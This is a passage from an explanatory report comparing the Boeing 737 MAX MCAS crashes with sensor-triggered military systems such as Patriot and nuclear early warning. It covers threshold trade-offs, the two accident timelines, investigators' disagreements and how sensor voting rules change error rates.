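# What aviation automation failures on faulty sensor data show about military triggers

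## What do a faulty airliner sensor and a false military alarm have in common?

Many automatic systems share a simple design. A sensor sends a reading to a computer, where software compares it with a limit that engineers chose in advance. If the reading is beyond the limit, the software starts or blocks an action. Smoke detectors work this way, as do parts of an airliner's flight controls, the missile batteries that armies use against aircraft, and the satellite networks that watch for nuclear missile launches.

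Software that responds to a sensor reading will respond wrongly if the reading is false, even when every line of code works as intended. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after flight software repeatedly pushed their noses down because of faulty sensor data. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Few writers have asked what we can learn about one kind of failure from the other.

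A *trigger* is a rule that starts an action when an input passes a set threshold. *Coded logic* means decision rules that engineers fix in software before an event, rather than judgments a person makes during it. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), classes two American weapons as coded logic: Aegis, which controls warships' air defences, and Patriot, the Army's ground-based air-defence missile system. In both, a given input produces a given output, and engineers can trace the reason afterwards. Machine-learning systems differ because developers train them on data instead of writing out their rules. The software in the 737 MAX crashes was coded logic, not machine learning.

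Being able to trace a failure afterwards offers only limited reassurance. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Washington think tank CNAS, Scharre (2016) cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. Even at the lower rate, the F-35 fighter, which has more than 20 million lines of code, would contain between 2,000 and 10,000 errors.

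Software can also do the opposite of triggering. A *veto* blocks an action, command or warning because the software treats the input behind it as unreliable. Triggers and vetoes can both go wrong in two ways. A *false alarm* occurs when the system reports an event that has not happened, and a *missed event* occurs when the system fails to report or act on a real one. A veto that rejects a true reading produces a missed event.

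### Why the threshold cannot solve the problem

Consider a kitchen smoke alarm, with invented numbers. Ordinary cooking gives an average reading of 10 units and a real fire gives an average of 16. Readings scatter around each average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. If the alarm sounds above a threshold *t*, then

- the false alarm rate is 1 − Φ((*t* − 10)/2), and
- the missed event rate is Φ((*t* − 16)/2),

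where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. With the threshold at 14, cooking sets off the alarm about 2.3% of the time and the alarm misses about 16% of fires. With the threshold at 12 the two figures change places. Over 10,000 dinners, the lower setting raises the number of false alarms from about 230 to about 1,590. While the two curves overlap, no setting removes both errors.

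The sensible setting for a fire alarm depends on how often fires happen and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Sounding the alarm makes sense when, given the reading, the probability of a fire times the harm from missing it exceeds the probability of no fire times the harm from a false alarm. Nuclear forces face a similar choice. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes early-warning and launch systems as a compromise between keeping arsenals safe and keeping them ready to launch at very short notice.

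All of this assumes that the sensor works. Suppose it reads 6 units too high. Cooking then averages 16 on the faulty scale, and an alarm with its threshold at 14 sounds at 84% of dinners. The owner could cancel the error by raising the threshold to 20, but only after discovering the error and measuring it. If a technician later repaired the sensor without resetting the threshold, the alarm would miss nearly 98% of fires. A threshold lets designers choose between two kinds of mistake under ordinary noise, but it doesn't protect against a broken sensor.

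### The wing, the vane and the tail

In the 737 MAX, the sensor measured *angle of attack* (AOA), the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Lift increases with this angle up to a critical point, around 15 to 18 degrees for many wing shapes. Beyond that, the airflow separates further from the wing's upper surface and lift decreases. Pilots call this a *stall*, and it can happen while the engines are running normally.

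Angle of attack is easy to confuse with pitch, which is how far the nose points above or below the horizon. An aircraft sinking fast with its nose level can still meet the air at an angle steep enough to stall. Several writers who draw lessons from the MAX describe its sensor as if it measured pitch, which makes the accident harder to follow.

The usual AOA sensor on an airliner is a vane, a small fin on the side of the fuselage that turns freely and lines up with the airflow. Electronics convert its position into a number. The 737 MAX has a vane on each side of the nose.

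The horizontal stabilizer is the small wing at the aircraft's tail. On the 737, pilots can tilt the whole stabilizer to *trim* the aircraft, so that the nose stays where they want it without a constant push or pull on the control column. The column moves the elevators, which are hinged panels along the stabilizer's rear edge. If the stabilizer tilts the wrong way and pushes the nose down, the pilots have to pull back on the column to keep the nose up.

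When the vane's angle-of-attack reading passed a threshold in certain flight conditions, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) tilted the stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. Boeing added MCAS because the MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled.

### From radar echo to missile launch

A military system usually has more steps between the sensor and the action. A radar picks up an echo, or a satellite picks up a source of heat. Software then *correlates* the detections. It joins successive echoes into a track, the estimated path of a single object, and matches tracks from different sensors so that one aircraft does not appear on the screen as two. During assessment, software and operators classify the object from evidence such as its speed, course and reply to an electronic request for identification. Someone then decides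 whether to engage. The final step is release, which means the launch itself.

The decision step varies most from one weapon to another. Scharre distinguishes between weapons that wait for a person's approval (a human "in the loop"), weapons that carry on unless a person intervenes ("on the loop"), and weapons that nobody can stop in time ("out of the loop"). Some systems can switch between modes. Patriot, for instance, can wait for an operator's approval or fire automatically at whatever it has classified as a threat.

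MCAS had a much shorter chain. It compared the reading from one vane with a threshold and moved the stabilizer without anyone's consent. The longer military chain offers more places to catch a false input, but it isn't necessarily safer, because each step also takes the operator further from the raw measurement. A person looking at a symbol labelled "hostile missile" may have no easy way to find out how weak the echo behind it was.

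### Ways an input can be wrong

A reading can be false in several ways, and a check that catches one may be useless against another.

- **Constant bias:** the reading is off by a steady amount, as when a mechanic fits a vane at the wrong angle.
- **Spike:** the value jumps to an extreme for a moment and then returns to normal.
- **Frozen value:** the reading stays put while the world changes, as when ice holds a vane in place.
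- **Corrupted data:** the sensor measures correctly, but a computer or data link garbles or mislabels the number on the way.
- **Forgery:** somebody supplies false data on purpose, which military writers call *spoofing*.

The Soviet false alarm of 1983 began when satellites picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds, according to Scharre. The light was real but was mistaken for the flame of a missile, so an inspection of the sensor for damage might have found nothing wrong. Decoys can cause a similar error, since a radar can report a decoy's position quite accurately even when the decoy is mistaken for a real target. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, which UNIDIR quotes, lists decoys, jamming and spoofing as causes of failure alongside coding errors and malfunctions.

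Automation can also fail when its inputs are correct. Eight American F-22 fighters once lost all their onboard computer systems as they crossed the international date line. Testers had not discovered how the software would react to the crossing, so better sensors would not have helped.

### Who has made the comparison

Few writers seem to compare airliner automation directly with military triggers. Most who write about the MAX have other industries in mind, while most who write about automated weapons rely on military accidents.

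In *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI*, Tallam (2025) uses MCAS as a warning for builders of advanced AI. Tallam faults its dependence on a single sensor, its ability to activate repeatedly, and the difficulty pilots had in overriding it. Those criticisms apply to other machines too, but the technical framing is weaker. Tallam calls MCAS "AI-driven" and treats it as a case of goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system applies a learned goal wrongly in a new setting. MCAS had learned nothing, as Tallam implies by describing it as a static rule-based system. The paper mentions military uses of AI only in passing.

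In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) examine the organization behind the software. Normalization of deviance is the process by which people come to accept an unsafe practice because it has repeatedly not ended in disaster. At Boeing, they argue, MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations, and its authority then grew through a series of changes, each assessed as acceptable. Boeing employees also did much of the safety analysis that the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, was supposed to oversee. The paper applies this pattern to AI companies. Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases can show how organizations drift towards failure but not how often drift ends in failure. The same limit applies to arguments from famous crashes to weapons.

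Two narrower works also do not discuss weapons. In *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm*, Bergstra and Burgess (2020) work as outsiders from public claims to look for possible flaws in how Boeing developed the software. Draeger (2023), in *The Autopilot Problem*, comes closest to a military perspective because she was a sergeant major at the US Army's Cyber Institute. She asks how people can know when a computer is giving them a wrong answer, but her subject is computer security, and she exempts combat from her advice to slow down.

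In the weapons literature, only Scharre discusses an airliner accident at length. His example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had disabled the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disengaged, and the crew stalled an aircraft that had been flying normally. Scharre uses the accident to show that complex automation can leave trained operators unable to understand what a machine is doing, so they correct the problem too late. He finds similar confusion in 2003, when Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft. He concludes that such accidents are rare but inevitable in complex systems whose parts quickly affect one another.

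Part of this comparison is strained. Scharre presents the Patriot crews as trusting automation too much and the Air France crew as trusting it too little, yet by his own account the autopilot had already handed over control before the Air France crew made its mistakes. More importantly, Flight 447 differs from the MAX crashes because its automation disengaged when the data went bad, whereas MCAS kept acting on bad data. Scharre was writing in February 2016, before the first MAX crash, so he could not have used the MAX, which is the closer case.

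UNIDIR discusses aviation in one paragraph and names no particular crash. It cites autopilots as evidence that a backup can itself cause accidents, because pilots may be distracted or may misunderstand what the system is doing even when it works correctly. It concludes that a human supervisor may be a poor backup for an autonomous weapon. In *Unintentional risks*, a talk given the same year, John Borrie (2016), one of the experts who contributed to the study, defines unintentional risks as those that arise if autonomous weapons do not behave as their designers and operators intended. A false input can cause such behavior.

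Other evidence comes from weapons themselves. John Hawley, who studied Patriot for the Army Research Laboratory, found an "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation" among its operators, and Scharre relies on this finding. CNAS (2017) and Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* both start from the Patriot shootdowns. *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* (Kania, 2018) adds the 1983 alarm and the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The airliner's own automation played no part in that shootdown.

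None of these sources compares MCAS with a weapon that fires on a false reading. The comparison is an inference from the structure the two systems share, and Scharre identifies where it is most likely to fail. Everyone involved in running a spacecraft or a nuclear power plant wants it to work safely, and he puts airliners in the same class. A military system has an adversary, who may be the source of the false reading.

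## How did one faulty sensor bring down two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft?

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. On both aircraft the left angle-of-attack sensor sent MCAS a reading far above the true angle.

A repairer had miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor before mechanics fitted it, while the Ethiopian Airlines sensor worked normally until it failed just after lift-off. But both aircraft ran the same software, which Boeing had designed assuming that pilots would quickly correct a malfunction.

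### Why Boeing added MCAS

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the aircraft, says in its *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that MCAS was meant to address how the control column felt in the pilot's hands. That is a more modest purpose than preventing stalls, though people often call MCAS an anti-stall system.

Boeing mounted the MAX's larger engines higher and further forward than those on the 737 NG, the previous generation. When the aircraft approached a stall or turned very hard, the engines made the control column feel lighter than American regulations allow. A light column at a high angle of attack makes it easy for a pilot to keep pulling towards a stall. MCAS restored the resistance by tilting the stabilizer nose-down, so the pilot had to pull harder.

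MCAS was a trigger for a rare event. A passenger aircraft seldom comes near a stall with its flaps up and its autopilot off, but a vane can fail on any flight. As with smoke alarms, if the real event is rare enough, many of the alarms will be false even when the device seldom malfunctions, and MCAS moved the tail in response to every alarm, true or false.

### The original logic, step by step

As Boeing first certified it, the system worked like this:

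1. The flight control computer checked that the autopilot was off and that the flaps, the panels that extend from the wings for take-off and landing, were fully up.
2. It compared the reading from one vane with a threshold that varied with the aircraft's Mach number, which is its speed as a fraction of the speed of sound.
3. If the reading was above the threshold, the computer tilted the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees a second. The total movement depended on the Mach number and the angle of attack. At low speed it could reach 2.5 degrees, which takes just over 9 seconds.
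4. Once the angle of attack had fallen well below the threshold, MCAS removed its nose-down movement and reset.
5. If a pilot pressed the electric trim switches on the control wheel, MCAS stopped. When the pilot released them, the system reset. Five seconds later, if the reading was still high, it went back to step 3.

With a working sensor, MCAS pushes the nose down, the angle-of-attack reading falls, and MCAS stops. A large constant error prevents this. If a vane reads 21 degrees too high, an aircraft climbing at a true angle of attack of 4 degrees appears to be at 25, well into a stall. Lowering the nose by a few degrees does not bring that reading below the threshold. MCAS therefore had no input indicating that its first movement had worked, or that the aircraft was now diving.

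The FAA identified a second weakness. Each command moved the stabilizer by a set amount from wherever it happened to be, without regard to how far it had already gone. Suppose the stabilizer starts at position *s*₀, the *k*th activation moves it nose-down by *d*ₖ, and the pilot then trims back by *p*ₖ. After *n* rounds the position is

*s*ₙ = *s*₀ − Σ(*d*ₖ − *p*ₖ), summed from *k* = 1 to *n*.

Unless the pilot fully reverses each movement of the stabilizer, the errors add up. Reversing only half of each 2.5-degree movement leaves the stabilizer another 1.25 degrees out of position each time, or 5 degrees after four movements. Eventually the elevators can no longer compensate, however hard the crew pulls back on the controls.

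Pilots normally press the trim switch to relieve a heavy column, but releasing it reset MCAS, so each correction allowed the system to activate again while the false reading stayed high. By the logic above, a pilot who never touched the switch would have faced only one activation during that time, but would have had to hold the nose up by force. The reset makes sense if a pilot's trimming means that one manoeuvre has ended and that any later high reading belongs to a new one. When a false reading stayed high, however, the software treated the same error as a new event after each reset.

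The flight control computer could accept an angle of attack that no airliner could sustain in flight, because the reading arrived labelled as valid. Each vane sends its signal to an air data unit, which checks the electrical circuit. If a wire breaks, the unit stops labelling the data as valid. But if a bird bends the vane or a repairer calibrates it wrongly, the circuit stays intact and the unit sends out a wrong reading with a valid label, which the FAA calls "valid erroneous" data.

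### Lion Air: the same fault on consecutive flights

Lion Air's mechanics had replaced the left sensor the day before the crash. *Indonesian aviation authority releases report on the Lion Air crash* (Keneally, 2019) reports that the newly installed sensor had an undetected bias of 21 degrees. The error dated from an earlier repair. Indonesian investigators could not establish that the mechanics had properly tested the sensor after installing it, and they confirmed that Boeing's existing procedure would have exposed the fault.

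The aircraft flew from Denpasar to Jakarta that evening. At take-off the *stick shaker*, a motor that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, started on the captain's side, and the two pilots' instruments showed different readings. The captain compared them with the standby instruments, decided his own were wrong, and handed control to the first officer. Once the flaps were up, the aircraft began to trim itself nose-down. The captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric motor that moves the stabilizer. When he later reconnected it, the problem returned, so he disconnected it again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed in Jakarta.

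They had found a remedy, but the next crew didn't learn of it. The captain's defect report mentioned disagreeing speeds and altitudes but left out the stick shaker and the cutout switches. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, links this incomplete entry to the failure to repair the fault.

The next morning's flight, Lion Air 610, began much as the previous one had. The captain's stick shaker activated, and the instruments showed conflicting speeds and altitudes. The pilots asked air traffic control what altitude and speed its radar showed. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down, and the captain pressed the trim switches to bring it back up. He did this more than twenty times. Meanwhile, the first officer searched the handbook for a checklist that matched the symptoms.

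For several minutes, the captain's corrections roughly cancelled the tail's nose-down movements. He then gave control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the nose-down movements began to add up. Neither pilot used the cutout switches. The aircraft hit the sea about 13 minutes after take-off, according to *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*, a page from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, which assisted the Indonesian investigation.

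The pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals. They also lacked an alert that might have helped them identify the vane as the problem. Boeing had intended every MAX to display the message "AOA DISAGREE" when the left and right readings diverged, but the FAA found that it worked only on aircraft whose airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack indicator.

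### Ethiopian Airlines 302: six minutes

The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) uses data from the aircraft's two flight recorders to give a timeline of the second crash. The captain was 29 and had 8,122 flying hours, 103 of them on the MAX. The first officer was 25 and had 361 hours in total. Boeing had delivered the aircraft less than four months before the crash.

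The take-off run and the readings from both vanes were normal. At 05:38:44 Universal Time, shortly after lift-off, the readings began to diverge. The left reading then jumped to 74.5 degrees in three-quarters of a second, while the right one peaked at 15.3 degrees.

Several systems used the left reading, and each gave the crew a different symptom. The captain's stick shaker started and ran almost to the end of the flight. His airspeed and altitude displays read too low because the computers use angle of attack to calculate both. An anti-ice caution light came on. The bars that guide a pilot's pitch disappeared from both displays, then reappeared a few seconds later.

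The autopilot pushed the nose down before MCAS did. The captain tried twice to engage it and got a warning each time, then succeeded on the third attempt, at about 1,000 feet above the ground. By then, the computer that handles stall warnings had used the false angle to calculate a minimum safe speed higher than the speed on the captain's display, so the autopilot lowered the nose to accelerate towards that minimum. The aircraft stopped climbing and began to descend, and the autopilot disconnected after 32 seconds.

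The captain had meanwhile called for the flaps to come up, and they finished retracting at 05:40:00, four seconds after the autopilot disconnected. Both conditions for MCAS were now met, and it immediately moved the tail.

The table shows the stabilizer's position from that point on. The scale runs from 0 units (fully nose-down) to 17, and one unit is roughly one degree. The crew had taken off with the stabilizer set at 5.6 units, and the autopilot had since reduced it to 4.6.

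| Time (UTC) | What happened | Stabilizer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | First MCAS activation, 9 seconds | 2.1 units |
| 05:40:14 | Captain trims nose-up, about 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 05:40:22 | Second MCAS activation, about 7 seconds | about 0.4 (calculated from the rate) |
| 05:40:28 | Captain trims nose-up, 9 seconds, and interrupts MCAS | 2.3 |
| 05:40:38 | Crew probably moves the cutout switches | 2.3 |
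| 05:40:43 | Third MCAS command, with the motor disconnected | 2.3 |
| 05:43:11 | Crew has restored the motor; two brief nose-up inputs | 2.3 |
| 05:43:21 | Fourth MCAS activation, about 5 seconds | 1.0 |

The second, third and fourth MCAS commands each came about five seconds after the captain had finished trimming, consistent with the reset rule, though the third moved nothing because the motor was off. MCAS also seems to have trimmed faster than the captain could. The captain's nine seconds of trimming recovered about 1.9 units, or roughly 0.2 units a second, compared with 0.27 for MCAS, which used the faster rate that the 737 normally reserves for flight with the flaps down. A pilot therefore had to hold the switch for longer than MCAS had run to undo a full activation.

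The first officer suggested using the cutout switches at 05:40:35, and the captain agreed. Switching off the motor stopped MCAS but left the stabilizer at 2.3 units, half its setting when the trouble started. To hold the nose up, the pilots pulled with an average force of 94 pounds (43 kilograms) over the next two and a half minutes, and the nose dropped whenever only one of them was pulling.

The engines were still close to take-off power. The flight management computer had detected that the left and right airspeeds disagreed and had stopped sending valid commands to the automatic throttle, but no explicit alert warned the crew. At 05:41:21 the airspeed on the first officer's display, which the faulty vane did not affect, passed the aircraft's maximum operating speed of 340 knots, and the overspeed clacker sounded. From then on, the stick shaker warned the crew that they were too slow while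 the clacker warned that they were too fast. The stall-warning computer later calculated a minimum speed above the aircraft's maximum speed, and it raised no alert about that either.

The Ethiopian aircraft was already at its maximum operating speed when the first officer tried to move the stabilizer by hand with the trim wheel, a mechanical backup beside the pilots' seats, and reported that it was not working. The wheel gets harder to turn as the speed rises and as the stabilizer moves further out of trim, because the airflow presses harder on the tail. The FAA later required Boeing to analyse and test these forces, and accepted that the system met the rules up to maximum operating speed.

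By 05:43:11 the crew had switched the trim motor back on, probably to regain electric trim. The captain tried again to engage the autopilot, and someone trimmed nose-up in two short bursts. MCAS then activated for the last time. In three and a half seconds the nose went from half a degree above the horizon to 7.8 degrees below it. The recordings end 23 seconds after that activation began, with the aircraft at 500 knots and its nose more than 40 degrees down.

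### The pilots as a safety barrier

Boeing's hazard assessment rated MCAS moving the tail when it should not as "Major" in normal flight, which is below "Hazardous" and "Catastrophic" in the certification rules. A designer must show that no single failure can cause a catastrophic outcome, but a major one only has to be rare, on the order of once in 100,000 flight hours. The rating therefore made it easier to justify a system that relied on one vane.

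The rating relied on Boeing's assumption that pilots would notice the nose going down, pull back, trim against the movement and, if it persisted, use the cutout switches. Boeing expected them to start responding within a few seconds. MCAS moves the tail by about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, so a crew that reacted that fast would face less than half of a full activation. If pilots took longer, or did only part of what Boeing expected, the failure could be much worse than "Major", and the rating would no longer justify using a single vane.

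The Ethiopian recordings give a rough idea of how quickly the crew responded. The captain was pulling on the column throughout, but he did not press the trim switch until 14 seconds after the first MCAS activation began, when it had already finished. He responded to the second activation in about 6 seconds, and the crew used the cutout switches about 38 seconds after the first one began. These times are not unreasonably slow for people handling several alarms close to the ground, but MCAS could put the aircraft badly out of trim in nine seconds.

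MCAS was also hard to recognise. Pilots learn to deal with a *runaway stabilizer*, in which the trim keeps moving when it should be still, but MCAS ran for a few seconds, stopped and started again. A trim wheel that turns by itself is also normal on the 737, because the Speed Trim System moves the stabilizer in manual flight as the airspeed changes. On earlier 737s, pulling back firmly on the column stopped the automatic trim from pushing the nose down. Boeing had disabled that feature while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling.

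The pilots were what Scharre, writing about weapons, calls "on the loop", meaning that the machine acted unless they stopped it. The safety of this arrangement depends on how likely the person is to recognise an error in time. The false reading that triggered MCAS also set off most of the alarms competing for the pilots' attention, which made the error harder to recognise just when they needed to stop the system.

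### What the FAA concluded from the crew who landed

By 5 November 2018, a week after the Lion Air crash, the FAA had data from the accident flight and the one before it. That day it made a preliminary risk assessment and decided it had to act urgently. Two days later it issued an emergency directive that told crews how to respond to unwanted nose-down trim, using a revised version of the runaway stabilizer procedure. The directive was an interim measure, and the MAX kept flying while Boeing worked on the software.

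The FAA took some reassurance from the crew who had landed in Jakarta, and concluded that "an average crew with no prior awareness could sort out the failure scenario" and deal with it using existing procedures. This was plausible, because the earlier crew had found the right switches without ever having heard of MCAS. Crews who had read the new directive ought to do better.

The FAA drew a conclusion about average crews from one success, when it also had one failure. Two crews had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor on consecutive flights, and the second crew had died. The first crew may not have been average, either, because an off-duty pilot was travelling in the cockpit and could watch the instruments while the other two flew. Their landing proved that a crew could cope, but it was very little evidence of how often crews would. Even if nine crews in ten managed it, one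 in ten sensor failures of this kind would still end in a crash.

Ethiopian Airlines had added the directive to the flight manual on 8 November 2018, and on the Ethiopian flight the first officer called for the cutout switches in under a minute. So the crew remembered the central step, but they missed the accompanying advice to relieve the force on the column with electric trim before cutting the motor out. Both they and the earlier Lion Air crew switched the motor back on after cutting it out. The Lion Air crew were able to cut it out again, but the Ethiopian aircraft was by then flying too fast for its crew to have a second chance.

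By 2020 the FAA had reached a different view, writing that neither accident crew had been able to manage the moving stabilizer along with the many other effects of a single failed sensor.

### Where the investigators disagree

None of the investigating bodies disputes that MCAS contributed to the Ethiopian crash, but they disagree about how much the pilots contributed and what broke the sensor.

The Ethiopian investigators blamed the software. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reproduces their probable cause, which opens with repeated nose-down commands from MCAS in response to a false angle-of-attack reading. Ethiopia's transport minister, Dagmawit Moges, described the same sequence to reporters, from the failed sensor to MCAS to the loss of control (Africanews, 2022).

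The French accident investigation agency, the BEA, had read out the flight recorders for Ethiopia. In a press release, the BEA (2023) agreed with the findings on MCAS but wanted a fuller analysis of what the crew did between the sensor's failure and the first MCAS activation. Its web page on the crash, *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, lists "inappropriate actions by the crew" (in French) after the sensor was damaged and before MCAS activated.

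That interval lasted 76 seconds, and much of what the Ethiopian crew did in it is open to criticism. When airspeed readings become unreliable, 737 pilots are supposed to switch off the autopilot and automatic throttle, then set a known combination of pitch and engine power. The crew instead tried three times to engage the autopilot and left the engines near take-off power. They also retracted the flaps while the stick shaker was running. MCAS could not have activated with the flaps extended, but the crew would not have learned this in training.

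America's National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took a similar view and went further. It accepted that MCAS played a role, but argued that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by managing the thrust and using the electric trim properly. The recordings lend this some support. Electric trim was available again for ten seconds before MCAS last activated, and the crew trimmed for only a small part of that time.

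These criticisms are fair, but they don't justify the design. Boeing's safety case depended on how ordinary, qualified pilots would behave after a sensor failure, and this crew fit that description. If a crew has to avoid every one of these mistakes to survive, the original hazard rating was too low. The crew's performance still matters for other accidents, because pilots who can't handle unreliable airspeed are also at risk in aircraft without MCAS. That seems to be why the BEA wanted more attention to that part of the flight.

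The Indonesian investigators found faults in the aircraft's design and certification, the airline's maintenance and the pilots' actions, according to *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019). In the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of accident investigation at the FAA, said the findings confirmed that Boeing had failed to ensure a safe design and that the FAA had not overseen it adequately.

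The cause of the Ethiopian sensor's failure is harder to settle. The NTSB believes that something struck the vane, most likely a bird. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau points to the aircraft's history of faults. In December 2018, pilots reported erratic altitude and vertical speed readings and said the aircraft had rolled while on autopilot. Three days before the crash, the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that supplies electricity, shut itself down. A power outlet in the cockpit had also failed. The bureau notes that a bird strike cannot explain any of these problems.

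That is true, but a bird strike does not have to explain them. The open question is why a vane that had been working normally jumped to 74.5 degrees in less than a second, just after take-off. A physical break fits that jump well, and the BEA also describes the vane as having ruptured. The anti-ice caution a few seconds later fits either theory, because the vane's heater would stop working if the vane broke off or the heater lost power. A bird strike seems more likely on this evidence, but it is not proven.

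The cause matters for preventing future sensor failures because better manufacturing and maintenance can reduce electrical faults but not bird strikes. MCAS would have behaved the same way in either case.

### A limit on what designers may ask of a crew

The FAA grounded the MAX from 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash, until November 2020. Boeing rewrote MCAS so that, among other changes, it compares both vanes before it acts. More broadly, the FAA required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system not depend on how promptly the crew carries out a *non-normal procedure* (a checklist for a malfunction).

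Pilots still have a role under this rule. Boeing revised or added eight crew procedures, and the FAA required new training. But designers can no longer rely on a quick response from the crew to prevent a crash.

The FAA applied the rule to more than the fault that had caused the accidents. While reviewing the system, Boeing and the FAA found that a failure inside the flight control computer could also move the stabilizer the wrong way. They judged this failure extremely remote, but it would have required the pilots to intervene promptly, so Boeing had to add a monitor that detects the erroneous command and stops it without pilot action.

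## Would comparing several sensors have been enough?

The 737 MAX had a second angle-of-attack vane, which was working on both accident flights, and MCAS could have used it. But Bergstra and Burgess point out that "use both sensors" is an incomplete design, because it doesn't specify which error the second sensor is supposed to prevent.

What MCAS should do when its two vanes disagree depends on its purpose. Suppose the left vane reads 25 degrees and the right one reads 4. If MCAS is meant to prevent a stall, failing to act could kill everyone on board, so one high reading ought to be enough to move the tail. If it is meant only to make the control column feel heavier, failing to act does little harm, and the software should move the tail only when both vanes read high.

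Bergstra and Burgess thought it very plausible that MCAS was not an anti-stall system, mainly because Boeing had repeatedly said it was not, though they noted that other writers disagreed. The FAA's explanation that MCAS corrected the feel of the column also supports this view. If MCAS was not an anti-stall system, false alarms were the error to guard against.

### What each voting rule does to the error rates

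Bergstra and Burgess use a small model of the choice. They place the angle of attack on a scale from 0 to 1, with a threshold *a* above which it is too high. Each sensor has a probability *f* of being defective, independently of the others. A working sensor gives the exact angle, while a defective one gives a random number from the scale, with every value equally likely, so it reads above the threshold with probability 1 − *a*.

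For a single sensor, then,

- the false alarm rate is *p* = *f*(1 − *a*), and
- the missed event rate is *q* = *fa*.

The rates for several sensors follow from *p* and *q*:

- **Both must agree:** a false alarm needs two false high readings, so its rate is *p*². One false low reading is enough to miss a real event, which gives 1 − (1 − *q*)², or about 2*q*.
- **Either suffices:** the two formulas swap places. The false alarm rate is about 2*p* and the missed event rate is *q*².
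- **Two of three:** any two sensors can outvote the third. The false alarm rate is 3*p*² − 2*p*³ and the missed event rate is 3*q*² − 2*q*³.

The table uses invented values, with *f* at 0.001 and *a* at 0.8.

| Rule | False alarm rate | Missed event rate |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.0002 | 0.0008 |
| Both must agree | 0.00000004 | 0.0016 |
| Either suffices | 0.0004 | 0.00000064 |
| Two of three | 0.00000012 | 0.0000019 |

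Requiring agreement makes false alarms 5,000 times rarer and doubles the missed events. Letting either sensor trigger the system makes missed events 1,250 times rarer and doubles the false alarms. With two sensors, a designer can only buy protection against one error by accepting more of the other. A third sensor reduces both, which is why Bergstra and Burgess recommended three vanes, or a larger odd number, for the MAX. (Some of the algebra in their appendix is wrong. They write, for instance, that the "either" rule makes missed events more likely, when their own assumptions make them much less likely.)

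For a system like MCAS, "both must agree" is clearly the better of the two-sensor rules, even though it doubles the missed events, because real events are rare. Suppose that one flight in 100,000 comes close enough to a stall to need MCAS. A million flights then contain about 10 real events. With one sensor they also produce about 200 false alarms, so 95% of all alarms are false. If both sensors must agree, false alarms fall to 0.04 per million flights, or one in 25 million flights. The rule adds only one missed event per 125 million flights, because so few flights have a real event to miss.

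### When sensors fail together

All the very small numbers in the table come from multiplying one sensor's error rate by another's, which is valid only if the sensors fail independently. In a *common-cause failure*, a single cause makes several supposedly independent sensors wrong together.

Suppose that 5% of false high readings come from a cause that affects both vanes in the same way. The 5% is only an illustration. The false alarm rate when both must agree becomes

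0.05*p* + (0.95*p*)² = 0.00001 + 0.000000036,

or about 0.00001. That is some 250 times the rate for independent failures, and the shared cause accounts for nearly all of it. A million flights would now bring 10 false alarms along with the 10 real events, so half the alarms would be false even though two sensors had confirmed every one of them.

A third vane of the same kind would hardly help with these false alarms. If the shared cause affects all three vanes, the false alarm rate under a two-of-three rule is also about 0.00001. The shared fraction could be well below 5% and still matter, because with these numbers shared failures outnumber coincidental ones once more than one false reading in 5,000 has a shared cause. A designer who wants fewer false alarms than two sensors give should therefore look for causes that could make both read falsely before adding a third.

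Maintenance is one possible source of an error that two sensors share. If the workshop that miscalibrated the Lion Air vane had repaired both vanes with the same badly adjusted equipment, both could have carried the same bias, and comparing them would not have revealed it. The FAA dealt with calibration separately from the software. The sensor's repair manual now includes an independent final check for bias, and before any MAX returned to service, its operator had to put each vane in a fixture that held it at a known angle and confirm the reading. This test can expose an error that both vanes share because it doesn't rely on comparing them with each other.

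### How Boeing rebuilt MCAS

The new software had to catch "valid erroneous" readings, which no check on a sensor's circuit will find but a comparison may.

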